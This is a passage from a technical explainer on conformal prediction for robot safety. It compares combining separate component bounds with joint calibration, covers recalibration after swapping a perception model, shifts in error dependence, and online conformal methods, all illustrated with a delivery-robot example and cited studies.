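The bound b₂ comes from the track data, and L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the prediction can move per unit of change in the starting pose. The inequality holds whenever neither component misses, so the two miss rates still add. It is hard to find an L that is both small and certain to be valid. If a model predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the next input, the per-step constants multiply. Over 20 steps, a constant of 1.05 per step becomes 2.7, and 1.2 becomes 38.

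Jahanshahi and Chen start from their calibrated radius of 0.0742, add 0.1315 for sensor noise, and double the sum to allow for the estimator's response. This limits how strongly sensor readings can disturb the estimate to about 0.41, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the noise. Strictly, the 0.1315 is slightly too small, because noise of up to 0.1 in each of two directions can reach a combined 0.141.

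If there are only a few possible states, engineers can check each one without needing a Lipschitz constant. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) simulate a robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. A network assigns each camera image to one of 15 states, and conformal prediction turns its output into a set of possible states. The robot may take an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Sometimes no action qualifies and the robot gets stuck. Raising the coverage of the sets from 95% to 99.5% made the robot leave the taxiway less often but get stuck more often.

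Their 95% figure applies to a single image, so a claim about a whole run needs stricter sets or a score for the whole run. They also acknowledge that the calibration images were not collected from the robot while it was driving with the safety rule on, and they leave recalibration for future work.

The other repair is to calibrate each component on the outputs of the components that feed it. *Pixels to Proofs* does this for a dynamics model that works on the output of an image encoder. The method compares the model's prediction with the same encoder's output for the next image, so it needs no true positions. This comparison cannot reveal an error that the encoder repeats. If localization always placed the delivery robot 20 cm too far to the left, the prediction and the comparison value would both be off by 20 cm and the score would be zero. The method therefore also calibrates a classifier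 of unsafe states on images with known labels.

The delivery robot's engineers could instead start the motion model from the estimated pose and compare its prediction with the surveyed position. The resulting bound includes the localization error, so it replaces b₁ + b₂. But it requires recordings of both components running together, so the two teams can no longer work separately.

### Replacing the perception model

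If the engineers install a better localization network and the robot drives as before, what they have to redo depends on how they calibrated the old system.

| Old calibration | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, with the other components tested on true states | Localization bound, then recompute the margin |
| Separate bounds, with the other components tested on the old network's output | Localization and every component that uses its output |
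| Joint score or combined margin | All scores and the threshold |

The first row is the modular case, and it requires a valid L for every component that uses the estimated pose. In the second row, even replacing the network with a more accurate one can invalidate another component's bound. For example, a predictor that has learned to compensate for the old network's typical errors may do worse without them.

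Rescoring everything may not require any new driving. If the engineers kept the camera images, the commands and the true paths from their joint records, they can run the new network on the old images, feed its output to the other components and compute 99 new scores. They must not have used these crossings to train the new network, and they must not try several networks on them and keep the one with the smallest threshold.

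Until the engineers have rescored the crossings, they can still use part of the old guarantee. If the motion model and the forecast do not depend on the localization output, the old joint bounds on those two components still hold in at least 94% of crossings. The engineers can calibrate the new network separately at 0.02 and add that to the old rate of 0.06, for a total of 0.08. A team that expects frequent updates to one component could calibrate the joint score at 0.04 from the start and reserve 0.02 for recalibrating that component.

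Logged data are not enough if the new network changes how the robot drives. The logs contain only images the camera took along the old path, and pedestrians may react differently to a new one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated this with a car and a pedestrian who keeps away from it, aiming for 90% coverage. A bound calibrated on a pedestrian who ignored the car had a radius of about 0.54, and its coverage fell to almost zero. The radius from their own method settled at about 0.78. Recalibrating after every change of plan also failed at first, because each bound came from data on the previous plan. Coverage recovered only once the plans had nearly stopped changing.

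Their remedy adds an allowance for the change itself. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others with an initial margin of 8 m, and the first recordings showed that 1.31 m would have been enough for that flight plan. They assumed that each metre of change in the margin could increase the prediction error by up to 0.6 m. The new margin r therefore had to satisfy r = 1.31 + 0.6(8 − r), which gives 3.82 m. After five updates, the margin was about 1 m.

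In that simulation, they calibrated a bound for each of the five drones and used the largest for all of them, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". Using the largest bound does not guarantee this, because if each drone has a 10% miss rate, the chance that at least one misses can be as high as 50%. The measured coverage still stayed above 90%. One likely reason is that their small-sample correction had already cut each drone's miss rate to between 1% and 2%.

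*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* discusses two alternatives. One reweights old recordings by their likelihood under the new policy, which must be estimated. The other recalibrates repeatedly until the results settle. It is guaranteed to converge under certain conditions, but it does not guarantee coverage after each update.

### When misses stop coinciding

Joint calibration has a weakness that separate bounds do not share. Suppose all three components miss only around four in the afternoon, when low sun blinds the camera, cleaners mop the floor and a nearby school lets out, so their misses fall in the same 6% of crossings. A joint threshold at δ = 0.06 then allows each component to miss in 6% of crossings.

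Later, the cleaners move to the morning and the school changes its hours. Glare, wet floors and crowds of children are as common as before, but they now affect different crossings. Each component still misses in 6% of crossings, so at least one component now misses in 18% of them. If each component had been held to a separate bound of 0.02, the same change would have raised that total from 2% to 6%, still within the operator's limit.

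In the terms of *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2021), the copula has changed while the individual distributions have stayed the same. Joint calibration estimates where the total failure rate lies between 6% and 18%, and its guarantee holds only while the dependence stays the same. The union bound assumes 18% whatever the dependence.

How much can go wrong depends on how much the engineers gained from joint calibration. The table assumes a large calibration set, a joint miss rate of 6% and equal miss rates for the three components.

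| Misses during calibration | Miss rate of each component | Total if misses never coincide later |
|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| A third are common to all three | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Independent | 2.0% | 6.1% |

The engineers can estimate this risk from their joint records by adding the rates at which the three components exceed their joint bounds. For the robot with a third of its misses in common, probably the most realistic of these cases, the total would rise by less than two percentage points.

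Methods with separate thresholds have the same weakness if they use joint records to loosen the bounds. When all the components rank the crossings in the same order, COINS with two exclusions each allows individual miss rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, so the total could reach 12%. The total could reach 15% with taking turns and 18% with the largest-rank method.

A combined safety margin fails in the opposite case, when errors that used to be independent start to coincide. In the earlier example with three normal errors, the calibrated margin was 0.27 m because the errors partly cancelled. If they later became equal in every crossing, the same margin would fail in about 18% of crossings, even though each error's distribution had not changed.

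Dependence between time steps is probably less likely to change from one building to another than dependence between components. A pedestrian who turns round at step 8 will spoil the later forecasts in any building, but how often glare and wet floors occur together depends on local routines. Taking the maximum forecast error over time and adding miss rates across components therefore protects against changes in dependence where they are most likely, because the sum bounds the combined miss rate however the components' misses overlap.

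Checking each component separately would not reveal the problem, because each still has its old miss rate. The engineers have to count the crossings where any component missed, which again requires true values for all three. A hundred new joint records would usually be enough to detect the extreme case, a total rate of 18%. If the engineers raise an alarm at 12 or more crossings with a miss, they will detect that rate about 96% of the time, and they will raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the rate is still 6%.

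### Full coverage on unfamiliar text

Kotte tested a joint maximum on new kinds of data. The thresholds for the three-stage language pipeline came from news sentences and had a 90% target. Kotte applied them unchanged to 500 tweets and 500 Wikipedia sentences.

| Test sentences | Separate thresholds, no correction | Union bound | Joint maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Twitter | 64.8% | 100% | 100% |
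| Wikipedia | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |

Kotte attributes the 100% to higher thresholds, which leave more room for a shift, and acknowledges that the guarantee requires exchangeable data. With no misses in 500 tweets, the miss rate on similar tweets, as Kotte measures misses, is probably below 0.6%. This bound does not apply to other kinds of text, and because both methods reached 100%, the test cannot show which handles a shift better.

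More than a third of the tweets failed the uncorrected thresholds, but none failed the higher union-bound thresholds, compared with 6.6% of the news sentences. If the tweets were just harder, more of them should have failed both. Their scores may bunch between the two sets of thresholds, similar to the tied scores that probably explain the joint maximum's high coverage on news.

Kotte's scores don't depend on the true answers. A sentence in which the pipeline finds no names gets the best possible score at the second stage, so coverage can go up when the first model misses an unfamiliar name in a tweet. A robot that scored its pedestrian forecasts this way would get very good scores whenever its camera failed to detect anyone.

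The extra margin can also disappear, as it did for the joint maximum on news sentences at the 80% target. Kotte reports that deliberately corrupting the inputs to the first stage eventually lowered coverage for every method. None of these tests isolates a change in dependence. A test that did would keep each stage's error distribution fixed and change only which errors occur together, for example by shuffling one stage's true errors between sentences.

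### Adding up long-run miss frequencies

Online conformal methods avoid the assumption that new data resemble the calibration data. They raise the threshold after each miss and lower it slightly after each success:

q_new = q_old + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 or 0 and η is the step size. After N rounds, the threshold has moved by η × (number of misses − αN). If the scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold cannot move by more than B + η in total, so the miss frequency must be within (B + η)/(ηN) of α. This holds for any sequence of errors, even if their distribution or their dependence keeps changing.

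The union bound also holds for long-run miss frequencies, because its proof works with an average over rounds in place of an expectation. If three components each miss in 2% of rounds over the long run, at most 6% of rounds contain a miss.

The operator, however, asked about crossings. If a round is one time step, a miss frequency of 6% still allows a miss in every crossing. The engineers could update once per crossing instead, but learning would be slow. With errors of up to 1 m and a step size of 5 cm, the method guarantees only that the miss frequency is within 21 percentage points of the target after 100 crossings, and it needs 2,100 crossings to guarantee a difference of at most one point.

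*CoCoNav* updates a separate threshold for each of its 12 forecast steps. Its robot can come too close to a pedestrian only if the one-step forecast misses, the tracker has lost someone, or the planner has found no action that passes its safety check. The method controls the frequency of the first event but only counts the other two. The proof adds all three frequencies, plus a remainder that shrinks slowly. With the relevant tuning constant set to 1, the remainder is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. The claim covers only the next action, after which the robot plans again. A claim about all 12 steps of a plan would require adding 12 frequencies, which would total 60% if each were 5%.

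In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) study a robot arm whose learned model predicts, in compressed form, what its cameras will show. They use the smaller of two error bounds, one updated online and one fixed by earlier calibration. An error can exceed the smaller bound only if it exceeds at least one of the two, so the frequency of such errors is at most the sum of the frequencies for each bound. In their simulation, this limits them to 30% of steps (20% + 10%), plus 17 divided by the number of steps, in at least 95% of runs. This guarantee is weak, but in hardware tests with delayed camera images, the method rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. Cao and Bansal note that the safety filter can make new runs differ from the calibration runs, which would invalidate the 95% figure.

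Online methods can also use a joint score. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) studies a quadcopter whose dynamics network keeps learning in flight, so in effect a component is replaced at every step. The method scores each ten-step window by the largest prediction error accumulated over any part of it. The result for a window arrives only ten steps later, so the method rotates through ten thresholds. Each window uses only one threshold, so the overall miss rate is the average of the ten thresholds' miss rates, not their sum. If each threshold has a long-run miss rate of 10%, then 10% of windows have a miss in the long run.

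In a five-second simulated flight, their bound held 98.8% of the time, against a target of 90%. When they froze the network, the errors grew and the bound grew with them. The bound still held 94.0% of the time, but the quadcopter could no longer fit through a narrow gap. Each threshold had been updated only about nine times by the end of the flight, too few for the long-run guarantee to mean much.

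All three groups measure prediction errors against the robot's own perception or assume that the state is known. A localization network that is always 20 cm off would therefore produce no recorded misses. Engineers could account for localization error by adding an offline localization bound, with its own miss rate, to an online bound that they update once per crossing. The long-run total miss rate would then depend on the actual miss rate of that one localization bound, which can be higher than its nominal 2% if the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance.
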